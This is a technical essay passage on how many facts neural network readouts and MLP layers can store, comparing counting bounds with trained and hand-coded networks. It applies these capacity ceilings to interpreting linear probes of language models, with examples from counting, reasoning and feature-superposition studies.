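The network needs several hidden units per label because the labels can again form an XOR pattern. Suppose the pairs (a, b) and (c, d) have a certain label, while (a, d) and (c, b) do not. Because the network adds the two tokens' vectors, any hidden unit's inputs for the first two pairs have the same sum as its inputs for the last two. The unit therefore cannot receive a larger input for both of the first two pairs than for both of the others. There are usually more labels than units, so labels have to share units.

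In their own solution, the researchers assign each label a set of hidden units and choose the token vectors so that all of these units are off for every fact with that label. The readout has negative weights from each label's units to its logit, and zeros everywhere else. The correct label's logit is therefore always zero. Every other label has a negative logit if at least one of its units is on, so the network makes a mistake only when all the units of some wrong label are also off.

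They compared this with a fully trained network and with a hybrid, which has hand-coded token vectors and a trained readout. The hybrid's hidden states are fixed, so training it is purely a linear classification problem. The exponent in the table describes how the number of facts grows with model size as the vocabulary, hidden layer and set of labels all grow together. An exponent of 2 means the number of facts is proportional to the number of weights.

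| Network | Facts stored at 90% accuracy, relative to trained | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 100% | 1.97 |
| Hybrid | about 29% | 2.04 |
| Hand-coded | about 10% | 1.93 |

At 100% accuracy, the hybrid still stores about 3.5 times fewer facts than the trained network. But the hand-coded network falls further behind the trained network as the models grow, and at one size it stores about 27 times fewer facts.

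### Comparison with the counting bound

The exponents agree with the bound for readouts with many classes. When a readout has as many labels as activations, the bound is between two and three random facts per readout weight over a wide range of sizes. The limit is about 690 facts for 16 activations, 10,000 for 64 and 2.4 million for 1,024, so it grows with the number of activations with an exponent of about 1.96. Allowing a 10% error rate raises the limit by about a quarter at 64 activations.

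The bound requires hidden states that do not depend on the labels. A fourth network in the comparison, with random token vectors and a trained readout, meets this condition. It stored significantly fewer facts than the hybrid, whose token vectors contain information about the labels. The entries of the hybrid's token vectors take only three values, so with V input tokens and d hidden units there are at most 3^(2Vd) ways to choose them. Multiplying the number of labelings by this factor gives a valid bound for the hybrid. With 64 units, 64 labels and 128 tokens, this raises the limit from about 10,000 facts to about 14,750, out of 16,384 possible pairs.

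The new limit also grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Any reasonably efficient storage method would therefore produce an exponent near 2, so the exponent does not show how close the hybrid is to the limit.

When the hidden states can depend freely on the labels, the limit on the readout no longer restricts the number of facts. The researchers construct a network that has one more hidden unit than input tokens and memorizes every possible pair. The additional unit is always on and acts as a bias. The first token switches off every other unit except its own, and the second token sets that unit to the number of the correct label. The readout can then pick out the label with weights of the form 2j and biases of the form −j², as in the earlier construction for concepts with many values.

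With 1,000 tokens and two labels, for example, the network stores a million facts. A readout of its 1,001 activations could fit only about 2,000 random labels if the hidden states were unrelated to them. The token vectors store the facts, so the readout only has to translate a number into a label. The researchers doubt that gradient descent would find a solution like this.

The number of facts a network learns in training is also not an upper bound on how many it can store. The researchers tested many variants of their architecture, and one with normalization, ReLU units and no biases did surprisingly badly. When someone else trained this variant in a later experiment, it learned at most 504 facts. But when they copied in the weights of a network trained without normalization, it got all 672 of that network's facts right. Normalization in this variant multiplies the logits by a positive number,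 so it does not change which one is largest. The variant can therefore store at least 672 facts, but training did not find weights that do so. With a bias added after the hidden layer, the network learned all 1,024 facts in the dataset.

The gap between hand-coded and trained networks may already have closed. One of the two researchers reports that AI agents have since found hand-coded solutions that perform about as well as trained ones, and sometimes slightly better.

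### Storing sets of likely tokens

In the simulations of Zucchet and colleagues, the hidden states are random vectors unrelated to the targets, so the counting bound applies without adjustment. They trained an output head to store a set of k tokens for each context. The main experiment used 128 activations and 128 tokens, giving 16,384 weights, with k between 1 and 32. They defined capacity as the largest number of contexts for which the head got at least 99% of the sets exactly right, using the median of five runs and the best of seven learning rates.

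The theory predicts that capacity is proportional to the number of weights and, for small k, inversely proportional to k, apart from logarithmic factors. The first prediction held for heads with 32 to 256 activations. However, the number of tokens in the vocabulary always equaled the number of activations, so the experiment did not test whether vocabulary size and activation count contribute equally to capacity.

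The second prediction held only approximately. On a plot with logarithmic axes, a capacity proportional to 1/k would give a slope of −1. The simple construction, which adds up each context's target logits times its hidden state, had a slope of −0.97. Trained heads had a slope of −0.77 and stored 7 to 15 times as many contexts as the construction.

The shallower slope makes sense if each weight stores a fixed amount of information. Specifying one token out of 128 takes 7 bits, and specifying a set of 32 takes about 100 bits, which is 14 times as much rather than 32 times. If the number of bits per weight stayed constant, the slope over this range would be −0.77, exactly as in the experiment. The capacities that Zucchet and colleagues give for two values of k fit this explanation:

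| Tokens in each set | Bits per set | Trained capacity | Counting limit | Bits stored per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23.3 | 1,028 | 10,400 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 66.3 | 385 | 3,200 | 1.6 |

The counting limit is 8 to 10 times higher than the capacity that training reached. Some of this gap arises because the bound counts every full ranking of the 128 tokens separately, although only the top k matter. Some of it may come from training, which minimized the difference between probability distributions rather than the number of incorrect sets. The experiment cannot show how much each cause contributes, because nobody knows the best possible capacity of such a head.

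Other measurements give similar amounts of information per weight. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) describes a small network trained to memorize a table of random bits. Over a reasonable range of sizes, it learned about 2 bits per weight, while the best hand-built construction reached 1.58. Cover's theorem also gives a capacity of 2 bits per weight for a two-class readout, which can fit two random labels per weight. But the theorem applies to a single readout of fixed hidden states, so it does not explain why a network that also trains its earlier weights reaches about the same figure.

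Constructions for larger fact-storing layers also have the right order of growth, but a worse constant than trained layers. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) gives one for multilayer perceptrons, the parts of a language model where a layer of hidden units sits between two weight matrices. The constructed layer stores F facts with on the order of F log F weights, the best possible order when the input and output vectors are spread evenly in all directions. Its capacity is 6 to 10 times lower than that of trained layers, a gap similar to those for the hand-coded network in the challenge and the simple construction for output heads.

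*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) constructs MLPs that match the information-theoretic limit on facts stored per weight, up to a constant factor, for some output vectors. It also finds a tradeoff between how many facts a layer can store and how well the rest of the language model can use them. As Hazy Research point out, the layer receives a noisy version of each input inside a language model, so a stored fact is useful only if the layer can still retrieve it despite the noise.

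## What the ceilings say about probes of language models

A probe's accuracy is evidence about a language model only if the probe could not have done as well on arbitrary labels. Cell counts show when this is true of training accuracy, but not whether the model itself uses what the probe finds.

### Fewer examples than activations

If a probe has no more training examples than activations, and the hidden states are in general position, every labeling is linearly separable, so perfect training accuracy provides no information about the labels. This is common because the hidden states of large models have thousands of activations and labeled examples are costly.

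In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) had the language model Gemma-4-31B-it choose between two routes through a small graph, and tested whether a probe could read places on the other route from the hidden state just before the answer. The probe had 2,625 training examples and each hidden state had 5,376 activations, a load of 0.49. At this load, a perfect fit by a two-class readout would prove nothing, even with a respectable margin. By Gardner's formula, random hidden states with random labels would still allow a readout that keeps every state at least 1.4% of its length away from the boundary.

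Sion's main probe was more complicated than a two-class readout. It scored six candidate places by combining the hidden state with an embedding of each place's name through two trained matrices. The matrix for the hidden state alone had 43,008 weights. Probes of the same design that looked for other places on the routes got 80–93% of training examples right but 24–31% of validation examples, where guessing would get 17% right. On a sealed test set, the main probe was right about both puzzles in a pair 2.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used simple features of the text and the model's choice.

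### More examples than activations

Training accuracy can be informative when there are many more examples than activations. Suppose a probe with 5,000 weights gets 95% of 50,000 training examples right. The load is 10 examples per weight, where the error-ball ceiling for random labels is 87.9%. By the same count, linear readouts can fit fewer than one in 10^3,600 possible labelings this well. The labels are therefore almost certainly not coin tosses independent of the hidden states.

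This inference requires independent labels but not general position, since coincidences among the hidden states only reduce the number of labelings. If the 50,000 examples are 3,125 puzzles in 16 versions each, and all versions of a puzzle share a label, there are only 3,125 independent labels for 5,000 weights. If the versions also have nearly the same hidden state, the probe can again fit any labeling of the puzzles. Sion's examples came from 226 families of up to 16 variants, so Sion kept each family whole in either the training or the validation set.

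Accuracy above the ceiling shows that labels and hidden states are related, but the relation may not be the one the researcher had in mind. In Sion's first task, only two places lay at the relevant depth, one on each route, so identifying the place on the chosen route was enough to find the other by elimination. On development data, a control that did this got 81.8% of pairs right, compared with 68.8% for a probe that predicted the unchosen place directly.

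Sion then built pairs of puzzles in which the model's choice and the vectors for the two candidate places were identical, but the correct answer switched. A decoder that receives only these inputs must give both puzzles the same answer, so its accuracy is at most 50%. Any accuracy above 50% would have to come from the hidden state just before the answer. The probe reached 52.1%, which is too close to 50% to show that the hidden state added any information. The same probe picked out a place on the chosen route from twelve candidates 88.6% of the time, so a weak probe alone does not explain the result.

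### Control tasks, held-out tests and untrained models

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. A control task gives each distinct word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Because words recur, a researcher can measure both accuracies on new sentences. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as multilayer ones but more selective.

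Cover's theorem suggests when a linear probe will do well on a control task. If every occurrence of a word had the same hidden state, a two-class control task with T words would assign random labels to T points. A linear probe could usually fit those labels perfectly if T were no more than about twice the probe's number of weights. Real hidden states also depend on context, which makes the task harder.

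The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property, and low selectivity as inconclusive. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives an example of inconclusive low selectivity. Its method, which obtains labels from the model through prompts, scored 74.5% on a control task and about 94.3% on the real one. This made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity can mislead in this way because hidden states identify words, so the random table of labels is the only other information a probe needs for the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states, a number that also increases with the probe's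 complexity.

More recent controls target particular shortcuts. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the correct answer when patched into another run. Early positions succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by recognizing the position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, so they must detect something besides position. Their AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

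Testing on held-out examples rules out memorization, so no ceiling is needed for that purpose. If the labels are assigned by fair coin tosses, a trained probe averages 50% accuracy on new examples, however many weights it has. With 1,000 independent test examples, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so 60% accuracy would be more than six standard errors above chance.

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 artificial conversations and tested them on fourteen other datasets. The probes apply a linear map to each token's hidden state and take a weighted average. At such low loads (few examples per hidden dimension), fitting random labels leaves the class of almost every new point undetermined. Yet probes for high-stakes situations and harmful replies in Gemma-3-27B-IT came within a few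 hundredths of their best AUROC with 80 examples, so the classes must differ along directions that can be found from a few examples.

A held-out test measures a probe's accuracy only on the kinds of example in the test. Checkervarty also trained probes on one kind of real conversation and tested them on other kinds. The median AUROC (chance is 0.5) was 0.87 for high-stakes situations and 0.75 for harmful replies, but only 0.59 for whether a reply followed the user's instructions.

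Held-out accuracy still does not show that the model learned the information in training, since a probe can also find patterns in the hidden states of an untrained network. Zhang and colleagues check for this with a randomly initialized model. Their method, V-probing, marks the relevant parts of a question with special tokens and trains the embeddings of those tokens together with a linear classifier. On their hardest true/false questions about chains of syllogisms, the probe reached 92.4% accuracy with the pretrained model and 51.7% with the random one. On the hardest true/false logic puzzles, the figures were 60.3% and 52.2%.

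They conclude that the random model does no better than guessing, but it reached 35–57% on four-way syllogism questions, where guessing gets 25%. Comparing against a random model is therefore more useful than comparing against guessing. It also covers labels that follow a simple rule, which their parameter-bits ceiling does not, because a probe could store such labels in few bits even if the model learned nothing relevant in training.

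### Clustered and low-dimensional hidden states

The upper bounds hold even if the hidden states are not in general position. Real hidden states may not be, since they form clusters and vary mostly along a few directions. In that case, a probe with more activations than examples may be unable to fit every labeling. If all the hidden states lie in an r-dimensional subspace, Cover's formula applies with r in place of d, and a probe without a bias has a capacity of only 2r random labels.

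Suppose instead that Sion's 2,625 hidden states lie only near a subspace, with ten directions accounting for 99.99% of their variation and noise spread evenly over the other 5,366 directions accounting for the rest. A readout can still fit every labeling by using the noise. But the noise makes up only 1% of a hidden state's length, so the margin for random labels falls from about 1.4% of the length to 0.014%. A margin that small requires large weights, which ordinary training discourages, so training may never produce such a readout.

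Researchers often summarize this kind of concentration with an effective dimension, commonly the participation ratio. This is the square of the sum of the variances along the principal directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. Ten equal variances give a ratio of 10. But the ratio cannot replace d in Cover's formula. If one direction has a variance of 4,000 and another 4,000 each have a variance of 1, the participation ratio is about 4, yet a readout of all 4,001 directions can typically fit 8,000 random labels.

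Manifold capacity, which Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky developed in 2018, takes the shape of the clusters into account. All the hidden states of one class or object form a manifold, and the capacity is the largest number of manifolds per dimension that a readout can separate. It equals Cover's value of 2 when every manifold is a single point, and falls to 2/M when each consists of M unrelated points.

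Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compute this capacity for two classes. They multiply each hidden state by its label, +1 or −1, and form the cone of all nonnegative weighted sums of these vectors. Then they project a random Gaussian vector onto the cone. The capacity is 2/N*, where N* is the average squared length of the projection and is roughly the number of dimensions a random subspace needs for the classes to remain separable in it.

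If 256 hidden states are all at right angles to one another, each contributes 1/2 to N* on average, because the random vector points toward it half the time. N* is then 128 and the capacity is 1/64, whatever the labels. If all the "plus" states coincide at one point and all the "minus" states at the opposite point, the cone is a single ray, N* is 1/2 and the capacity is 4. A probe fits the training examples perfectly in both cases, so its training accuracy is the same for tight classes as for arbitrary ones, while the capacity differs by a factor of 256.

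### When every view of an object must get the same label

Some clusters have an exact structure because they consist of transformed versions of the same input. An image classifier, for example, should give a picture the same label wherever the object appears in it. *Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations* (Farrell, Bordelon and colleagues, 2021) extends Cover's theorem to networks in which each such transformation of the input multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix. Earlier work on manifold capacity assumed that the clusters have random orientations, which is far from true of these networks.

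Suppose each transformation rotates the hidden state a quarter turn in the plane. The views of one object might then be (3, 1), (−1, 3), (−3, −1) and (1, −3). These add up to zero, so without a bias, a readout's weighted sums for the four views also add up to zero. No such readout can label all four views "plus".

A readout can label every view correctly exactly when some readout can label the average view of each object correctly. If the weighted sums for all views of an object have the same sign, the sum for its average view has that sign too. If some weights work for the average views, averaging those weights over all the transformations gives new weights that assign every view of an object the same sum as its average view. The average views lie in the subspace that the transformations leave unchanged. If this subspace has d₀ dimensions and the average views are in general position within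 it, Cover's formula gives the share of separable labelings, with d replaced by d₀, or by d₀ + 1 if the readout has a bias.

For example, a convolutional layer with 64 channels on a 10 × 10 grid has 6,400 activations. If the transformations are the 100 shifts of the grid, with wraparound at the edges, the unchanged subspace contains only the states that are constant within each channel, so d₀ is 64. A readout without a bias could fit random labels for about 12,800 unrelated hidden states, but for only about 128 objects if it must label all their shifted copies correctly. Farrell and colleagues found that their formula matched simulations with untrained and trained convolutional networks.

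The exact formula probably has little direct use for language models, since few changes to a text multiply the hidden state by a fixed matrix. For instance, renaming the places in one of Sion's puzzles leaves the correct route the same but could change the hidden state in a complicated way.

### Separability during reasoning

Chun and colleagues measured manifold capacity while language models reasoned in writing. In the main task, models evaluated nested true/false expressions with 31 operations, working through one operation at a time. In a second task, models read a description of an applicant, compared details such as age and income with thresholds, and combined the results into a decision. Each test used 256 examples. The table gives the number of correct final answers.

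| Task | Model | Correct out of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| True/false expressions | Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 254 |
| True/false expressions | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 248 |
| True/false expressions | gpt-oss-20b | 200 |
| Eligibility, fixed format | Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 256 |
| Eligibility, free wording | Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 213 |
| Eligibility, free wording | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 166 |

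For each operation, the researchers grouped the hidden states by whether its result was true or false. In every case, the capacity for this grouping rose sharply just before the model wrote the result and then fell. It rose again, though less, when a later operation required the result. This second rise occurred even when the researchers prompted the model to replace the earlier results with asterisks, so it was not just preparation for writing them out. Throughout the reasoning, two estimates of the effective dimension stayed at around 10.

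In layer 20 of Ministral, probe accuracy on held-out examples stayed above 90% while the model worked on the next two operations, even though the capacity had fallen almost to its level for random labels. Chun and colleagues suggest that the model still retains the result at this stage, but no longer in a form that is ready for use.

The measurements support the first part of this interpretation better than the second. A low capacity means the classes are too spread out to remain separable in a random low-dimensional subspace. But the later layers of a model do not read random subspaces, because training can fit their weights to whatever directions carry the result, as it does for the probe. Chun and colleagues also caution that models may rely on nonlinear computations that manifold capacity does not capture, and that the pattern may not hold for larger models or open-ended problems.

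### What a low linear ceiling means

A hidden state may contain the answer even if no linear readout can be accurate. Suppose the hidden states of two equally common classes are spread evenly around two circles centered at the origin, one class at radius 1 and the other at radius 2. The best dividing line touches the inner circle and cuts off a third of the outer one, so the best linear accuracy is 2/3. But the length of the hidden state determines the class, so the ceiling from Fano's inequality is 100%, and a probe that also receives the squared length as an input can reach it.

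Finding the best probe by exact search is impractical with thousands of activations, so a low score may also reflect a poor probe. Sion's original probe, which represented each place by an out-of-context embedding of its name, could not reliably identify even places named in the prompt. When Sion instead used the hidden state at the place's name in the prompt, accuracy for the first place on the chosen route rose from near chance to about 96%. A negative result is therefore weak evidence until the same probe has succeeded on something the hidden state is known to contain.

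### Counts that a model gets wrong

Counting is a clear case of a probe reading information that the model fails to use. In *Count Me If You Can* (ICML 2026), Bai and Mehrotra studied two models with about 30 billion parameters. When the models gave a wrong count, a linear probe could still recover the correct one from their activations. Large counts were harder to tell apart than small ones because the average hidden states of neighboring large counts were three to six times closer together. Suppressing parts of the late layers improved accuracy on large counts by up to 20% without reducing it on small ones.

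Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, give detailed figures for seven models. They asked each model how many words were in a list of 3 to 15 common words. Their probe computes one weighted sum of the last layer's activations and rounds it to the nearest whole number. The last two columns cover only the lists the model miscounted.

| Model | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy | True count, on errors | Model's answer, on errors |
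|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 57.5% | 92.7% | 89.1% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70.4% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88.7% | 95.8% | 86.4% | 44.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 32B | 40.2% | 93.5% | 93.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.2% | 91.9% | 90.2% | 66.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30.2% | 96.2% | 95.3% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.5% | 97.9% | 96.4% | 76.3% |

Each probe was trained on only 416 of the 520 lists, fewer than the number of activations, so its training accuracy would not have been evidence. The figures in the table come from lists left out of its training. With shuffled labels, the same procedure was right about 7% of the time, close to the 1 in 13 expected by chance. The last column shows how often a second probe, trained to predict the model's answer, predicted it correctly when the model was wrong. This probe did worse than the first for every model, so the true count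 was easier to read than the model's wrong answer.

However, the probe did not find a general counter. When Ait Hou and colleagues trained it on lists of 3 to 10 words and tested it on lists of 11 to 15, it got every list wrong, and its average prediction leveled off at about 10.

A probe and an output layer can disagree because they apply different weights to the same hidden state. If the count changes only the second activation, and the output rows for all digits have a zero there, the count cannot affect the digits' logits. Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues report a nearly identical case in *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, in which the output weights for digits are at right angles to the subspace that contains the count. A correction to the output matrix that changed about 0.001% of the parameters restored accuracy on single-digit counts by up to 80% across six models.

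Other studies locate the failure elsewhere. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) attributes it to how information is routed within the model. In Qwen 2.5 32B, Ait Hou and colleagues found that the output layer favors the correct digit when applied to the middle layers, but later layers override it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the output weights cannot detect the count at all, although the tasks and models differ.

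Interventions come closer than probes to showing what a model uses, but they are also hard to interpret. Reversing and halving the output of one late block corrected 20–25% of errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes similar mistakes. In Qwen 2.5 32B, this change fixed 84 answers and broke 182. Another common test removes the direction a probe found and checks whether performance drops. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing one direction does not test whether the model depends on the information. If a second direction carries the same information, the model can still use it after the first is removed.

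### Reading many features at once

A text can have many features at once, such as its language, its tone and the people it mentions. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) ask how many activations a layer needs for linear probes to read every feature. In their setup, there are m possible features, and at most k are active in any one text. Each feature has its own vector, and the hidden state is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value. Each probe must recover its feature's value to within a fixed error ε for every combination of k features.

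The difficulty is interference, meaning that a probe for one feature also responds slightly to the vectors of others. In the worst case, k of these responses have the same sign and add up, so each must be smaller than about ε/k. Random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions have dot products of about 1/√d, so d must be of order k²/ε². Keeping the dot products this small for all pairs of features adds a factor of log m. Garg and colleagues prove that, for a fixed ε, on the order of k² log m activations are enough, and that any choice of vectors and probes needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) × log(m/k).

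This is compatible with the result that 2k activations are enough for an output layer to single out any set of k labels, because that result allows a freely chosen hidden state for each set. In the earlier example with six labels, the hidden state for {2, 5} was (140, −69, 14, −1). The same construction gives (4, −1, 0, 0) for label 2 alone and (10, −1, 0, 0) for label 5 alone. Their sum, (14, −2, 0, 0), produces the logits 12, 20, 24, 24, 20 and 12, so it selects labels 3 and 4 instead of 2 and 5.

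| Hidden state | Readout | Activations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen freely for each set | linear, with any margin | 2k |
| Chosen freely for each set | linear, random rows, margin of order 1/√k | order k log(m/k) is enough |
| Sum of feature vectors | nonlinear | order k log(m/k) is enough |
| Sum of feature vectors | linear | order k², up to logarithms |

Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for features that are either present or absent, when each probe only has to distinguish the two, provided that k is less than √m. The gap between the two results therefore does not arise because one concerns numerical values and the other only which labels are present. The extra activations are needed because the hidden state is built by addition. Garg and colleagues leave open what linear probes can read when the hidden state is not such a sum. The 2k result answers part of this question,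 but only for sets of labels and with margins that may be extremely small.

The k² requirement applies to the worst combination of features, and typical combinations are much easier. For example, suppose 100,000 features have random vectors in 5,376 dimensions, and each feature has a probe that classifies it as present if the probe's sum exceeds 1/2. The proof guarantees correct answers for every combination of up to five active features. With 100 active features, the interference has a standard deviation of only about 0.14, so each probe is right about 99.99% of the time. But the 100,000 probes together make around 12 mistakes per text, so exact-match accuracy is almost zero.

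A probe's direction can differ from the direction in which the network stores the feature. Suppose the vector for "cat" is (1, 0) and the vector for "happy" is (1, 1). A probe for "cat" that ignores "happy" must point along (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from the vector for "cat". Garg and colleagues show that the two directions can be almost at right angles even when the probe is accurate. A researcher who adds the probe's direction to the hidden state to make the model write about cats may therefore mostly change other features.
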